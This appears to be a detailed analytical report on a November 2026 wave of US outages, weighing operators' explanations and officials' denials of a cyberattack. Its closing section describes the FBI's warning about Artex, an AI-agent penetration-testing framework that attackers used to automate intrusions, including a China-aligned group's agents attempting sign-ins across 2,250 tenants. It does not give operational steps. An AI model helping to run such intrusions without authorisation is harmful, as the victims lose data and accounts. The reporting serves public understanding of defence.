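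- **14 November:** The FAA blamed an "equipment issue" during a network upgrade. Transportation Secretary Duffy said the contractor L3Harris had been updating old technology at a remote site, according to Berger and Rose (2026), in *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*.
- **17 November:** The FAA had paused router installations across the country, as Revell (2026) reports in *FAA pauses router installations nationwide after tech issue caused Friday's ground stop*.
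- **30 November:** L3Harris (2026) blamed an incompatibility between two types of router.
- **1 December:** The head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, told a House subcommittee that the preliminary root cause was the "bad installation" of a new router.

L3Harris was replacing the network's copper telephone lines, which were becoming impossible to support, with fibre optic ones. On 13 November, a new router, a device that directs data through a network, was installed at a site in El Dorado, Arkansas, despite a problem with the fibre line there, according to Inquisitr's *FAA chief Bryan Bedford says botched router install caused nationwide ground stop* (2026). *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (Chappell, 2026) adds that the contractor had been trying to solve a network problem.

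ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) gives the rest of Bedford's account. Because of the fault in the line, the router "couldn't configure itself properly". It set off a "firestorm" of messages that flooded the network and overwhelmed an older system.

One router in Arkansas could disturb air traffic control in most of the country because routers constantly send one another updates about which connections are working. A faulty connection can cause a router to send a stream of these updates, and the routers that receive them may pass them on. These messages can reach every site on the network, whereas a cut cable would have isolated one site. The installation also took place on the day of the failure, so the explanation fits both the timing and the symptoms.

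#### The dispute over who was at fault

The companies involved disagree about the root cause. L3Harris says that its investigation found the incompatibility "despite years of exhaustive technical analysis", and that the move from copper to fibre made it worse. It has asked the router's manufacturer for a software change. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) supplied a device, which L3Harris installed, to convert signals from older telephone-style circuits into data packets. According to Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, HPE said that this device performed "exactly as it was configured and did not fail", and that HPE does not make the router for which L3Harris wants new software.

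All these accounts could be true at once. A device on a faulty line could work exactly as configured and still send messages that another type of router handled badly. If removing any one of these conditions would have prevented the failure, each of them was a root cause.

Those involved have a strong interest in which cause is blamed. L3Harris would be responsible for a bad installation, and a manufacturer for incompatible equipment. Duffy, who wants $50 billion to modernise air traffic control, has a reason to stress how old the network is. Outsiders should therefore be cautious about what each of them says about the others.

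The dispute between L3Harris and HPE is, however, some evidence against an attack. Either company could have deflected blame by pointing to a hacker, but they argued about routers instead. This isn't decisive, because a break-in through a contractor's equipment would embarrass the contractor too. But the dispute is about who made a mistake, and the parties agree that L3Harris's own work came just before the failure. So investigators know who made the change and that the contractor was supposed to be making such changes.

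It is harder to say whether undoing the change restored service. L3Harris says it has taken immediate measures to prevent a repeat, and the FAA's pause on installations suggests that the agency believed its own explanation. Neither tests that explanation well, because L3Harris had already moved thousands of sites and connections to fibre "largely without service interruption", completing more than 70% of the planned move. A few weeks without installations or outages are therefore weak evidence. Reproducing the flood with the same routers in a laboratory would be a better test.

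Investigators began examining the equipment within two days. The FAA and L3Harris tested routers from Texas and Arkansas with help from the FBI, Juniper and Cisco, according to *FAA ground stop* (Kite, 2026). Juniper and Cisco make routers, so they had the expertise to find faults in one but were not neutral about whether a router was to blame. This testing is the most substantial outside check in any of the seven cases. The FAA's explanation is still less settled than Microsoft's, because Bedford called the root cause preliminary.

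### Five shorter explanations

The other operators' explanations, as ABC News collected them on 18 November, were at most a few sentences long.

JPMorgan Chase blamed a "software bug". Walker adds that the bug was internal and delayed transactions involving other banks. That explains why customers of other banks also had trouble. A transfer between two banks needs a response from both, so if Chase responds slowly, a Wells Fargo customer sending money to a Chase account may see the delay in the Wells Fargo app. Because Chase is the largest US bank, many transfers involve it.

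But almost every program has bugs, and the phrase "software bug" doesn't specify which program was at fault, when Chase introduced the bug or what triggered it on 16 November. It also doesn't rule out an attacker, since hackers often exploit bugs to break in. "Internal" makes an attack less likely, but that is only the bank's description.

Apple was a little more specific, saying that "an internal update caused some outages this morning". If the update affected a system that several services share, it would explain why Apple Pay, the App Store and iCloud failed together. When Apple made the statement, many of its systems were working again and it was still restoring others. The explanation would be much stronger if Apple had said that the systems recovered when it withdrew the update.

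The NSA worded its explanation more carefully, saying that it had "experienced temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance". This gives the timing of the slowdown but doesn't say that the maintenance caused it. Readers would naturally infer that it did, because engineers change systems during maintenance and changes often break things. However, someone hiding an attack on a classified network could use the same sentence, and the public can't inspect the network.

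United gave the least information about the cause of its outage. The Air Line Pilots Association, which represents United's pilots, said the problem affected "multiple pilot-facing applications, including crew communications and messaging systems". This is consistent with delayed departures, since airlines have to coordinate their crews before a flight can leave. The union's description confirms which systems failed, but a bad update, a failed server or an intruder could have caused the failure.

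Marriott said that a technical issue had affected sign-in on its website and app, and that it had restored them with help from its technology partners. Sign-in trouble deserves a closer look than some other faults, because attackers often try stolen passwords on many accounts at once, and a company may block sign-ins to stop them. Marriott's statement that it had checked for a link to cybersecurity is therefore more useful than only mentioning a technical issue. But the company finished that review on the day of the outage, so it can't have been very thorough.

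Dhar, the data scientist who complained that nobody had fully explained anything, told ABC News that the public was getting "little bits of information – dribs and drabs". That is a fair description of these five explanations, except that Microsoft had released its final report four days before ABC News published the remark.

How firmly a company denied an attack had little to do with how well it explained its outage. United flatly denied a link to cybersecurity but said almost nothing about the cause. Apple named a cause, and ABC News quotes no denial from the company.

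| Failure | Stated cause | Who stated it | How specific | Outside check | Wording of any denial of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | A latent Windows defect, set off by reduced capacity, Teams traffic and peak demand | Microsoft, in its post-incident report | Very: software, month and triggers | User reports match the timing but can't confirm the cause | It had "no evidence of a cyberattack or security breach" (Spiker's paraphrase) |
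| FAA | A new router on a faulty fibre line flooded the network | Bedford; L3Harris blames incompatible routers | Very, but the root cause is preliminary and in dispute | Juniper, Cisco and the FBI helped to test routers | No indication of a "nefarious act" (the White House, in CBS News) |
| JPMorgan Chase | A "software bug" | Chase | Slightly: a type of fault | User reports confirm the trouble only | None in ABC News |
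| United Airlines | A "technology issue" | United | Not at all | The pilots' union confirmed the symptoms only | Not related to cybersecurity (ABC News' paraphrase) |
| Apple | "An internal update" | Apple | Somewhat: a type of change | User reports confirm the trouble only | None in ABC News |
| Marriott | A "technical issue" with sign-in | Marriott | Slightly: the function that failed | Partners helped with the repair but were not independent | "Our review found no indication that the disruption was cybersecurity-related" |
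| NSA | Trouble "during scheduled routine maintenance" | NSA | Slightly: the activity under way | Bloomberg's unnamed source confirmed the trouble only | None in its statement, which says that critical capabilities "remain fully operational" |

### The patching explanation

Officials and outside experts also offered an explanation for the whole wave of outages. They said AI now finds software flaws so quickly that organisations have to install many patches (software changes that fix flaws, often in security) at once, and some patches break the systems they are meant to protect.

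Senator Warner, a senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in Kitson's *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (2026) that AI tools find weak spots faster than ever, which puts "enormous pressure" on companies and agencies to repair them immediately. He said the systems they are repairing "weren't built to handle that pace of change".

The danger is greatest in legacy systems, meaning old equipment or software that is still in use. These systems are often hard to change safely because other programs may depend on their quirks, and the people who understood them may have left. An organisation would normally test a patch on a copy of the system, install it on a few machines and wait, but waiting is also risky when attackers may find the same flaw within days. Kitson quotes Steven Jackson, a professor of information science at Cornell University, as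 saying that it is hard to correct such systems without breaking something else, especially "under duress, under time pressure".

Each step in this argument is plausible, and there is good evidence for the first. Google's 433 fixes in a single Chrome update show how fast the number of known flaws has grown. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic has also claimed its Claude Mythos model found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities in existing software. Arun Sundararajan of New York University told ABC News that detection had improved dramatically but correction had not sped up equally. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, suggested that Silicon Valley now moves fast to fix things but still breaks them inadvertently.

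None of this shows that a patch caused any particular outage in November.

#### What Congress heard and what operators documented

The most direct support for the patching explanation comes from private statements to Congress. Tangermann cites a *Washington Sun* report that Wall Street and NSA sources had told Congress that updates meant to stop future AI attacks were triggering the outages. A congressional official told the newspaper that organisations were pushing through many patches at once, "more than the system was designed for".

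These sources may well have had inside knowledge, and a bank executive speaking to Congress has some reason to be careful. But their account reached the public third-hand, without identifying a patch, system or date, and it could refer to outages in general. Tangermann's title overstates the claim, because "it was AI" suggests that AI broke the systems, whereas the sources described people breaking them while preparing for AI-assisted attacks.

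The operators' own explanations look different:

- Microsoft blamed a defect in a software change from July. Its summary describes neither that change nor the planned maintenance in November as a security repair.
- The FAA's failure followed the installation of new equipment. Its contractor was replacing copper lines because they were becoming unsupportable, and it had been doing so long before November.
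- Apple described its change as an internal update, which could have been a security patch, a new feature or something else.
- The NSA called its maintenance scheduled and routine. Organisations do install patches during routine maintenance, but the phrase doesn't suggest an emergency.
- Chase blamed a bug without saying where it came from. A patch can introduce a bug, as can any other change.
- United and Marriott did not identify a change at all.

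These explanations do not establish that a security patch caused any of the seven failures. The failures at Chase and the NSA are the most likely to have been caused by one, because of what banking and NSA sources told Congress, and Apple's update is another possibility. Microsoft and the FAA have given the most detailed explanations, and their failures fit the patching account worst.

Some reporting used "patching" loosely, for almost any technical change. Walker writes that most of the outages "have been attributed to software patching", but lists a bug at Chase, a technology problem at United, a flood of traffic at the FAA, and a bug, more traffic and less capacity at Microsoft. Kitson more accurately traces almost all of the outages to routine maintenance or bugs. Director of National Intelligence Clayton also used a broader phrase than "patching", telling the House that the outages were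 associated with "maintenance and technical changes".

On Monday, Homeland Security Secretary Mullin suggested that AI systems able to write code might be contributing to the outages. By Tuesday, according to Tangermann, he was blaming "new technology" that organisations had put "on top of really old computer systems". That explanation fits the FAA failure fairly well, since a new router overwhelmed an older system, but it doesn't fit Microsoft's, where the bug was a few months old and did more harm on the newer machines.

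#### The objection that these were ordinary cascades

Fong-Jones, the Honeycomb engineer, rejected the idea that AI was behind the outages, saying the cascading failures she described to Walker had "nothing to do with shipping code with AI".

The two best-documented cases support her. At both Microsoft and the FAA, a local fault spread until it overwhelmed a much larger system, and neither organisation's explanation depends on AI. In the other five cases, the public statements are too short to show whether a fault cascaded through the operator's systems.

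Her objection doesn't refute the patching explanation, however, because a cascade is how a failure spreads, and something still has to start it. A hurried patch could start one, as could a router or a spike in traffic. Fong-Jones also said that the outages had nothing to do with writing code. That goes too far in Microsoft's case, because a code change in July introduced the defect, and the gateways would have handled the traffic without that change.

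Other experts blamed pressures older than the rush to patch. David Woods, an emeritus professor of systems engineering at Ohio State University, told Walker that organisations were "cutting out the tests" and other safeguards to work faster and more cheaply. Microsoft's tests did miss the bug, but the company said this was because they used the wrong traffic and hardware, and it did not mention cuts. Kitson also cites Kalle Lyytinen of Case Western Reserve University, who said that companies were employing fewer people to maintain their systems and replacing some of them with AI, which doesn't understand how a whole system fits together. That could make outages more common and longer, but he did not link it to a particular failure in November.

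If patching caused several of the outages, there would be a harmless explanation for why they happened so close together. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy organisation, found this explanation reassuring because it meant there had been no attack, but he was less reassured that critical infrastructure depended on old systems with serious flaws. The explanation rules out an attack only for outages that a patch caused, and only if the patch was genuine, because attackers sometimes hide malicious code in software updates.

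## What federal agencies checked and what they said

Federal agencies were better placed than any other outsiders to check the operators' explanations. Some can examine equipment or demand records, others spy on foreign hackers, and all can compare accounts from different organisations. Within six days of the first failure, senior officials were denying an attack, but they published almost nothing to support the denials. The value of those denials as evidence therefore depends on what the agencies could have seen.

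### What each agency can learn

Two of the seven failures hit government systems. The NSA runs its own network, and the FAA's contractor works for the government, so investigators could access the equipment directly. They depended much more on the companies' cooperation at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United, Apple and Marriott.

The FBI investigates computer crime. Its agents can interview a company's engineers, copy its logs and compare any suspicious code with code from other cases. They can demand records with a subpoena or search a company's systems with a warrant. But to get a warrant, they have to convince a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime, which is hard when all they know is that an app has stopped working. In the first days, the company usually decides how much the FBI sees.

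The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps companies and civilian federal agencies protect their systems. It isn't a police force, and it normally enters a private company's network only by invitation. A 2022 law directs CISA to require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. That period begins only when a company has reason to believe such an incident has happened, so a company that mistakes an attack for a software bug has nothing to report.

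CISA had also lost employees in cuts the year before and had not had a Senate-confirmed head since early 2025, according to KSL's *Takeaways from Mullin's testimony on cyber outages, the Texas-LSU flight and immigration*. In November 2026, President Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir, to lead it. The rest of Homeland Security has little direct technical access to companies' systems, so the secretary relies mostly on what CISA, the FBI and the companies tell him.

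The intelligence agencies watch the attackers instead. They intercept foreign communications, monitor servers that hacking groups use and recruit informants, so they may learn of an attack before the victim does. They can't find a software bug this way, and the law restricts their spying on Americans. If they hear nothing, that is some evidence against a large campaign by a foreign state, in which many people would have to communicate. It is much weaker evidence against an attack by a small criminal gang, particularly one inside the United States.

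Chase differed from the other cases because regulators can demand a bank's records. *FBI Finds No Cyberattacks Behind Widespread Tech Outages* (Williams, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the Treasury Department and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, asked whether Chase had contained the problem and properly notified its customers. Those questions are mainly about the consequences of the failure, but the regulators could also have asked for proof of the bug.

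The agencies' main advantage is that they can compare cases. Chase's engineers see only Chase's logs, whereas the FBI can check whether the same intruder left traces at both Chase and Microsoft. Federal officials were therefore better able to deny a coordinated attack than to deny that hackers had caused any one outage. But if none of the companies found or handed over any traces, the FBI had nothing to compare.

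An earlier case shows how officials depend on companies for information. After a large outage in February 2024, the phone company AT&T said, based on an "initial review", that it had made a mistake while expanding its network. Neowin's *AT&T offers a vague explanation for today's cellular outage* reports that the FBI and Homeland Security were looking into it, and that the White House spokesman John Kirby repeated the company's explanation. His statement was therefore not independent confirmation. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates phone companies, published its own investigation five months later and also blamed a faulty network change.

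In March 2025, by contrast, an unnamed Trump administration official called an outage at the social network X a cyberattack the day after it happened. SecurityWeek's *US Hasn't Determined Who Was Behind Cyberattack That Caused Outage* adds that the government had no specific intelligence on who was responsible. So officials can recognise an attack before they can name the attacker, and the administration had been willing to acknowledge one. This carried little risk, though, because X's owner, Elon Musk, had already blamed hackers.

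### The denials of 17 November

Homeland Security Secretary Mullin claimed "98 percent certainty this isn't a cyber attack" in an interview on the business channel CNBC on Tuesday 17 November, quoted in Rosciglione (2026), *Trump Goon Cornered on Spate of Major Outages*. When presenter Joe Kernen asked whether the cause was really just "some weird server in Arkansas", Mullin first replied, "There's no cyber threat that's taking place." Kernen's colleague Becky Quick objected that officials had said only that they saw no signs of an attack, not that there definitely hadn't been one. Mullin then conceded that "nothing's 100 percent" and gave the 98 percent figure.

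Mullin, the secretary responsible for CISA, offered no evidence for his denial beyond saying that the government had "the experts in the room". His explanation for the companies' failures came from the owner of a technology company, who had asked not to be named. The owner had told him that today's computers could not keep up with the programs running on them. This was one businessman's general theory, not a finding about Chase or United. Mullin said the FAA's failure was a separate problem, caused by 50-year-old equipment. He may have had better grounds for his denial, but he didn't say what they were.

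Mullin also argued that the government had no reason to hide an attacker. If there were somebody to blame, he said, "it'd be great because we'd be able to punch them back". That is plausible for Iran, since the United States was already at war with it, but less so for China or Russia, whose leaders President Trump was about to meet in Shenzhen. Quick pointed out that Iran would have a reason to keep quiet about an attack, since it wouldn't want to be bombed. The fact that nobody had claimed responsibility was therefore weak evidence against an Iranian attack.

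Director of National Intelligence Clayton told Fox Business the same day that officials were "not seeing this as a cyber attack incident." According to *Rubio says 'zero' information that US outages are linked* (Price and Cooper, 2026), his explanation was that security upgrades had taken longer than planned or run into unexpected trouble.

Clayton was blunter in remarks that the White House later circulated and that Conservative HQ's *No Indication of a Cyberattack* reproduces. "This is not a cyberattack," he said, and "not a coordinated effort by a nation state". He said officials saw no "indicia", or telltale signs, of a coordinated or state-sponsored attack, and could be "fairly confident" because they knew those signs and had looked for them before. This reasoning is sensible for attackers whose methods the agencies know. It is weaker for new methods, and people in November were worried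 that AI had given attackers new ones.

He was equally confident about the cause. He said many institutions were installing patches, and some systems were "not coming back as expected" or were failing to hand work over to other systems. But he didn't name any of the institutions or patches.

Secretary of State Rubio, who is also Trump's national security adviser, then spoke to reporters in Manila, where he was travelling with the president. Price and Cooper describe his appearance as unexpected. Trump had offered little reassurance, saying of the Chase outage, "It's life." Even his former press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, had urged the White House to be more transparent.

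Rubio named more kinds of attacker than his colleagues did, saying there was "zero evidence or any reason to believe" that any of the incidents involved hackers, criminals, another state or "a malign actor of any kind". He also denied that the incidents were connected. Nava (2026), in *Rubio insists 'zero evidence' that widespread US tech outages, cyberattacks are linked*, quotes him as saying, "Each of them are distinct and they are different in their causation."

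He added that officials knew the reason for the failure in "some cases", and that it was "highly technical". If they knew the causes in only some cases, they could not yet have been sure that every cause was different. Rubio's statement is also hard to reconcile with Clayton's. If a rush to install patches caused many of the outages, those outages were related, though not through an attacker. The two statements are compatible only if "distinct" means that each system failed in its own way.

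### The hearing of 18 November

The next morning, Mullin, Clayton and the FBI's deputy director, Christopher Raia, testified at the House Homeland Security Committee's annual hearing on threats to the country. The committee had scheduled the hearing long before the outages (Giaritelli and Deese, 2026, *Cyber concerns and outages hijack worldwide threats hearing in Washington*). An early notice, the committee's *Worldwide Threats to the Homeland*, lists only Mullin and Raia as witnesses, so Clayton may have joined because of the outages. CISA sent no witness of its own.

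Clayton gave the most careful of the official statements in his opening remarks. "I understand the timing of these incidents can raise questions, and it should," he said, according to *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing* (Gooding, 2026). "Based on what we know today", he continued, the incidents were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes". He added, "They are not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack." He said that this followed "a great deal of diligence", as ABC News quotes him, or "digital diligence", as Gooding does. Williams adds that intelligence officials had reviewed the incidents with other agencies and private cybersecurity specialists.

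"Associated with" is weaker than "caused by", and it would fit the NSA's slowdown whether or not the maintenance caused it. The denial is also incomplete because it doesn't mention a criminal gang attacking a single company. *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) quotes another, even narrower answer from Clayton, that the events of the previous ten days were "not an orchestrated attack by a foreign malign actor". He could not have said that there had been no attacks in those ten days, because one had come through Optimizely.

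According to KSL, Mullin was now "98% confident" that the outages had "nothing to do with our adversaries hacking or going after our systems". He had given the same figure on CNBC, but there he denied a cyberattack of any kind. "Adversaries" usually means hostile states, so the later claim was narrower, though he may not have intended the difference. Williams reports that Mullin admitted so many disruptions in such a short time were unusual, and that officials had been asking companies whether the disruptions shared a cause.

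He also defended the government's response to the halt in flights against criticism from Democrats. "The whole of government went to work," he said, adding that more than 4,000 planes had landed without a single incident. That is evidence that pilots and controllers coped well, but it has no bearing on what made the network fail.

Mullin and Clayton testified under oath, so lying would have been a crime. That makes their testimony better evidence than a television interview, where an official risks only embarrassment. But officials under oath can still be wrong, and any who relied on what companies told them could have unknowingly repeated a company's mistake.

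#### The FBI's review

Raia, speaking for the FBI, said its cyber teams had been involved in the various investigations "from day one" and that "at this point" there was "no indication whatsoever" of malicious cyber activity related to any of the incidents. He added that the bureau would keep investigating.

The FBI's work on the FAA failure is the best documented, because its agents helped test the routers. For the companies, Raia's phrase could mean anything from agents reading server logs to a phone call with the security department. By the time of the hearing, the FBI had also been able to investigate Microsoft's outage for almost six days, but those at Apple, Marriott and the NSA for only about one.

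Matishak's summary of the incidents includes Microsoft, the FAA, the banks and the NSA, but not Apple or Marriott, so Raia's phrase "any of those incidents" may not have covered all seven failures.

#### Questions about the NSA network

Representative Dan Goldman, a New York Democrat, asked Clayton whether internal software changes or some other technical problem had disrupted the NSA's classified network. Williams does not report an answer from Clayton.

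Clayton oversees the NSA, so he didn't have to rely on a private company's account. He could have asked for the maintenance records and found out who had changed what. But the NSA also has the strongest reasons for secrecy, because a detailed explanation could help foreign spies understand a classified network. The public may never get that explanation, even if the cause was harmless.

#### Advance notice of major upgrades

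Mullin first proposed on CNBC that companies tell customers in advance about scheduled upgrades and the disruptions they might cause, so that conspiracy theorists and self-appointed experts would be "a little more relaxed". At the hearing, according to Matishak, he said that the administration would ask industry for more information about big patches before they took effect. This request would not impose a legal duty on companies.

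A maintenance notice that customers received the day before an outage would be useful evidence, because the company couldn't have invented it afterward. If a service fails an hour after an announced upgrade, the upgrade is the most obvious possible cause.

However, attackers can learn from a public notice when a company's systems will be weakest, and a notice about a security patch can reveal a flaw the company hasn't repaired yet. Attackers could also strike during the announced period, knowing that people would blame the upgrade. A confidential notice to the government would avoid most of these problems, but the public would again have to trust officials.

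Advance notice would have explained few of the November failures. Microsoft could have announced its maintenance, but its engineers didn't know about the bug that made it dangerous. The FAA's contractor had already replaced equipment at thousands of sites, and hardly anyone would have noticed one more announcement about Arkansas. Notice might have helped most at Apple, which blamed an internal update. Chase, United and Marriott didn't say they had been changing anything.

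### How strong the denials were

At 10:43 a.m., during the hearing, the White House posted *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026), which included remarks by Clayton and Rubio. According to Williams, Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that day that he had seen no evidence of malicious activity and noted that the operators had publicly identified internal causes.

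The table puts the flat denials first and the statements about a lack of evidence last.

| Speaker | Wording | Kind of denial | Attacks it leaves open | Evidence made public with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clayton, in remarks the White House circulated | "This is not a cyberattack" | Flat | None | None; he said that officials had looked for known signs |
| Mullin, 17 November | "98 percent certainty this isn't a cyber attack" | Nearly flat | None, but he allows a 2% doubt | None |
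| Clayton, 18 November | "not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack" | Flat but partial | Separate attacks by criminals | None; he named a general type of cause |
| Mullin, 18 November | "nothing to do with our adversaries hacking" | Nearly flat but partial | Attacks by criminals | None |
| Raia, 18 November | "no indication whatsoever" | No evidence found | Any attack not yet detected | None; he said that FBI teams had taken part |
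| Rubio, 17 November | "zero evidence or any reason to believe" | No evidence found | Any attack not yet detected | None |
| White House, 18 November | "no indication of a coordinated cyberattack, state-sponsored activity, or malign actor" | No evidence found | Any attack not yet detected | The remarks of Clayton and Rubio |
| Himes, 18 November | No evidence of malicious activity (Williams' paraphrase) | No evidence found | Any attack not yet detected | He pointed to the operators' public explanations |

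Raia had better evidence than Clayton or Mullin, because his agency had investigators on the cases, but he claimed less. His "at this point" accurately described an unfinished inquiry. Himes's agreement is useful because, as a Democrat, he had no interest in protecting the administration, and members of his committee receive classified briefings. But he said he relied partly on the operators' public statements, so his agreement isn't fully independent confirmation.

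Mullin began to say "90" before correcting himself to 98%, which suggests that he was expressing strong confidence, not reporting a calculation. It is also unclear what "this" referred to. If he meant the whole series of outages, he was allowing a 2% chance that hackers had caused any of them. If he meant each of the seven failures separately, and their causes were independent, the chance that at least one was an attack would be about 13% (1 minus 0.98 to the seventh power).

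Mullin's 98% figure is also less impressive than it sounds if attacks rarely cause such outages. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts with a 5% chance of an attack reaches 98% confidence that there was none after seeing evidence only 2.6 times as likely without an attack as with one. Someone who starts at 30% needs evidence about 21 times as likely. Viewers who already thought an attack improbable therefore learned little from the figure, and those who thought one quite likely could not check whether Mullin had evidence that strong.

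### After the hearing

Officials stood by their denials in the following days. The White House communications office confirmed the same position to Conservative HQ, a political website, which published the exchange on 23 November. Microsoft had released its detailed report by then, so the public had much better grounds for believing the denial in that case than on the day of the hearing.

On 1 December, the head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, gave a House subcommittee his account of the router in Arkansas. It was specific enough for the contractor and the equipment makers to challenge, which nobody outside the government could do with Clayton's "maintenance and technical changes".

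## Whether the FBI's Artex warning was about the outages

On Tuesday 17 November, while cabinet members were denying a cyberattack, an FBI warning about hackers using AI was spreading on X. The warning was four days old and concerned break-ins and data thefts that had been going on since August, but at least one news site concluded that the FBI was contradicting the administration.

The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) was a FLASH, a notice that gives organisations technical details of a current threat. The FBI dated it Friday 13 November. By the end of that day only Microsoft and the FAA had had failures, so the FBI can't have written the notice in response to the other five.

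### How an old notice became news

The FLASH was labeled TLP:CLEAR, which means anyone may share it, and the FBI's Dallas office shared it on X the following Tuesday. The times below are Eastern. Those for the two FBI posts are approximate and come from the posts' ID numbers, in which X encodes the time of posting.

- **9:19 a.m.:** Todd, in *FBI ARTEX Alert*, an article on the security news site SecureWorld, gave the notice's correct date and treated it as a warning about intrusions.
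- **10:01 a.m.:** The Dallas office shared the notice in the post that went on to pass 5 million views.
- **12:23 p.m.:** Save Jersey's *FBI Issues Urgent Warning Over AI-Powered Cyberattacks* (2026) placed the warning "amid" a wave of nationwide disruptions in its headline.
- **By 1:53 p.m.:** Laila (2026), in *FBI Issues Global FLASH Advisory Warning About Cyberattacks Amid Widespread Outages*, wrote that the FBI had issued the notice "on Tuesday". Her article, for the website The Gateway Pundit, listed the recent outages just above the FBI's text.
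- **2:05 p.m.:** Raw Story's *'Seems like something'* (2026) called the notice an "FBI outage warning" that contradicted Trump officials.
- **3:24 p.m.:** The FBI posted a clarification on X.
- **3:35 p.m.:** ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026) dated the alert to the previous week and reported that an FBI official saw no link to the outages.

Laila made the most serious mistake. She dated the FBI warning to Tuesday, after flights, banks and email had failed, which would make it look like a response to those failures. A reader who copied her article to the forum Free Republic commented underneath, "What'd we say yesterday? Enemy action!"

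Save Jersey was accurate about the timing, but "amid" suggests a connection that nobody had established. Raw Story was wrong to say that the FBI and the officials contradicted each other. Both could have been right, because hackers can use an AI tool against some organisations while others have software bugs.

### What the FBI's clarification said

The FBI wrote that it had released the advisory the week before because, "as we head to the end of the year", it was "important for Americans to protect themselves against criminals and state actors" who were "using SI to run familiar techniques at machine speed". According to Stanton, it added that it had "seen cyber actors use ARTEX to conduct campaigns" against organisations around the world.

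The post corrected the date but didn't say that the notice was unrelated to the outages. When Stanton asked the FBI for comment, a spokesperson pointed to the same post. Someone who already distrusted the government could have noticed that the FBI had avoided saying whether the notice and the outages were connected.

That afternoon, an FBI official whom ABC News didn't name denied a connection outright. ABC paraphrased the official as saying that Artex did not appear to be connected to the trouble at the NSA and Chase, the malicious code that came through Optimizely, the upgrade that led to the halt in flights, or the Outlook outage. This is much more useful than the post on X because it names particular events. However, "does not appear" allows for later evidence of a connection, and the list omits United, Apple and Marriott. Apple and Marriott had failed only that day, so the official may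 not have considered them. The FBI's broader denial at the next morning's hearing partly addressed these omissions.

### What Artex is

Artex is a tool for penetration testing, in which an organisation lets specialists attack its systems to find weaknesses before criminals do. People can also use it to attack systems without the owner's permission.

A developer with the username Autumn-27 released Artex in July 2026 on the code-sharing site GitHub. It was open source, so anyone could copy and change it. The FBI traces malicious use to at least August. The developer said the tool was only for authorised tests and took it down on 8 October after reports of abuse. Copies, modified versions and a commercial edition called Artex Pro remained available.

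A user describes a goal in ordinary language, and Artex divides it into steps for AI agents, which run programs, read the results and choose what to do next. It can work on many targets at once. Artex has no AI model of its own and relies on outside ones, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. Cheap models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were the most common on the attackers' installations that researchers examined.

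Artex helps attackers mainly by making them faster. In some intrusions, they went from first targeting an organisation to gaining administrator-like powers in under three hours. The FBI also warns that Artex lets people with little technical skill run complicated attacks. In South Korea, attackers used it against financial institutions and stole the personal information of roughly 67,000 people.

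The FBI's notice sounded stranger than it was because the FBI writes "SI", for "super intelligence", where most people would write "AI". Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that an executive order from the Trump administration requires this. Outside the government, "superintelligence" usually means an AI far more capable than any human, but the FBI was writing about language models that anyone can use. The clarification on X used "SI" without explaining it, so some readers may have thought that hackers had a new and more powerful kind of AI.

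By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex consoles, the control panels used to run the tool, that anyone could reach over the internet. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) cites a later count of 8,427 between 1 June and 24 November. About 90% of those first appeared after the developer had removed Artex from GitHub, so the removal didn't stop its spread. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second covers almost six months and may include consoles that have since disappeared. Neither is a count of attackers, since security researchers run Artex too.

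#### The error about 2,250 customers

The FLASH overstated the reach of one supply-chain attack, in which an attacker reaches many organisations through a supplier they all use. The supplier was ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. The FBI wrote that the attack "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants". A tenant is one customer's separate area in a cloud service, so this sounds like more than 2,250 break-ins.

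Microsoft, which had investigated the attack, described it differently on 21 October. It blamed Storm-0940, its name for a group aligned with the Chinese state. According to The Hacker News, the group's AI agents "attempted to sign in" to 2,250 tenants. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that the group could "reach" the tenants at 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute. At that rate, one attempt on each tenant takes about 47 seconds. The number of tenants therefore mostly shows how quickly the group could attempt sign-ins and gives little indication of how many succeeded.

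The word "reach" may have caused the error, because it can mean either contacting a system or getting into it.

*Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) quotes Microsoft's summary that most of the group's targeting "wasn't successful" but that the group gained lasting, privileged access at "many organizations". The number of break-ins is therefore probably well below 2,250, though Microsoft's summary doesn't give it. It is unconfirmed whether the FBI has since changed its sentence to refer to attempted sign-ins. Stanton was still repeating the claim about access on the evening of 17 November.

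Another campaign had a similar gap between attempts and successes. The Hacker News reports that the security company CrowdStrike linked Artex to an October attack on more than 200 organisations, and that the attackers planted malicious software at nine of them, less than 5%. People who read in November that one attack had breached 2,250 organisations would have overestimated what Artex could do to American companies in a week.

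### Whether the outages looked like Artex attacks

The attacks in the FLASH end with somebody stealing data or controlling accounts, whereas in November people mostly lost the use of a service. The FBI says Artex automates intrusions from the first search for weaknesses to the removal of data. Neither of the two campaigns the FBI singles out, in South Korea and at ConnectWise, was an attempt to shut down a service. This is evidence against a link between the warning and the outages, but an intrusion can still lead to an outage in two ways.

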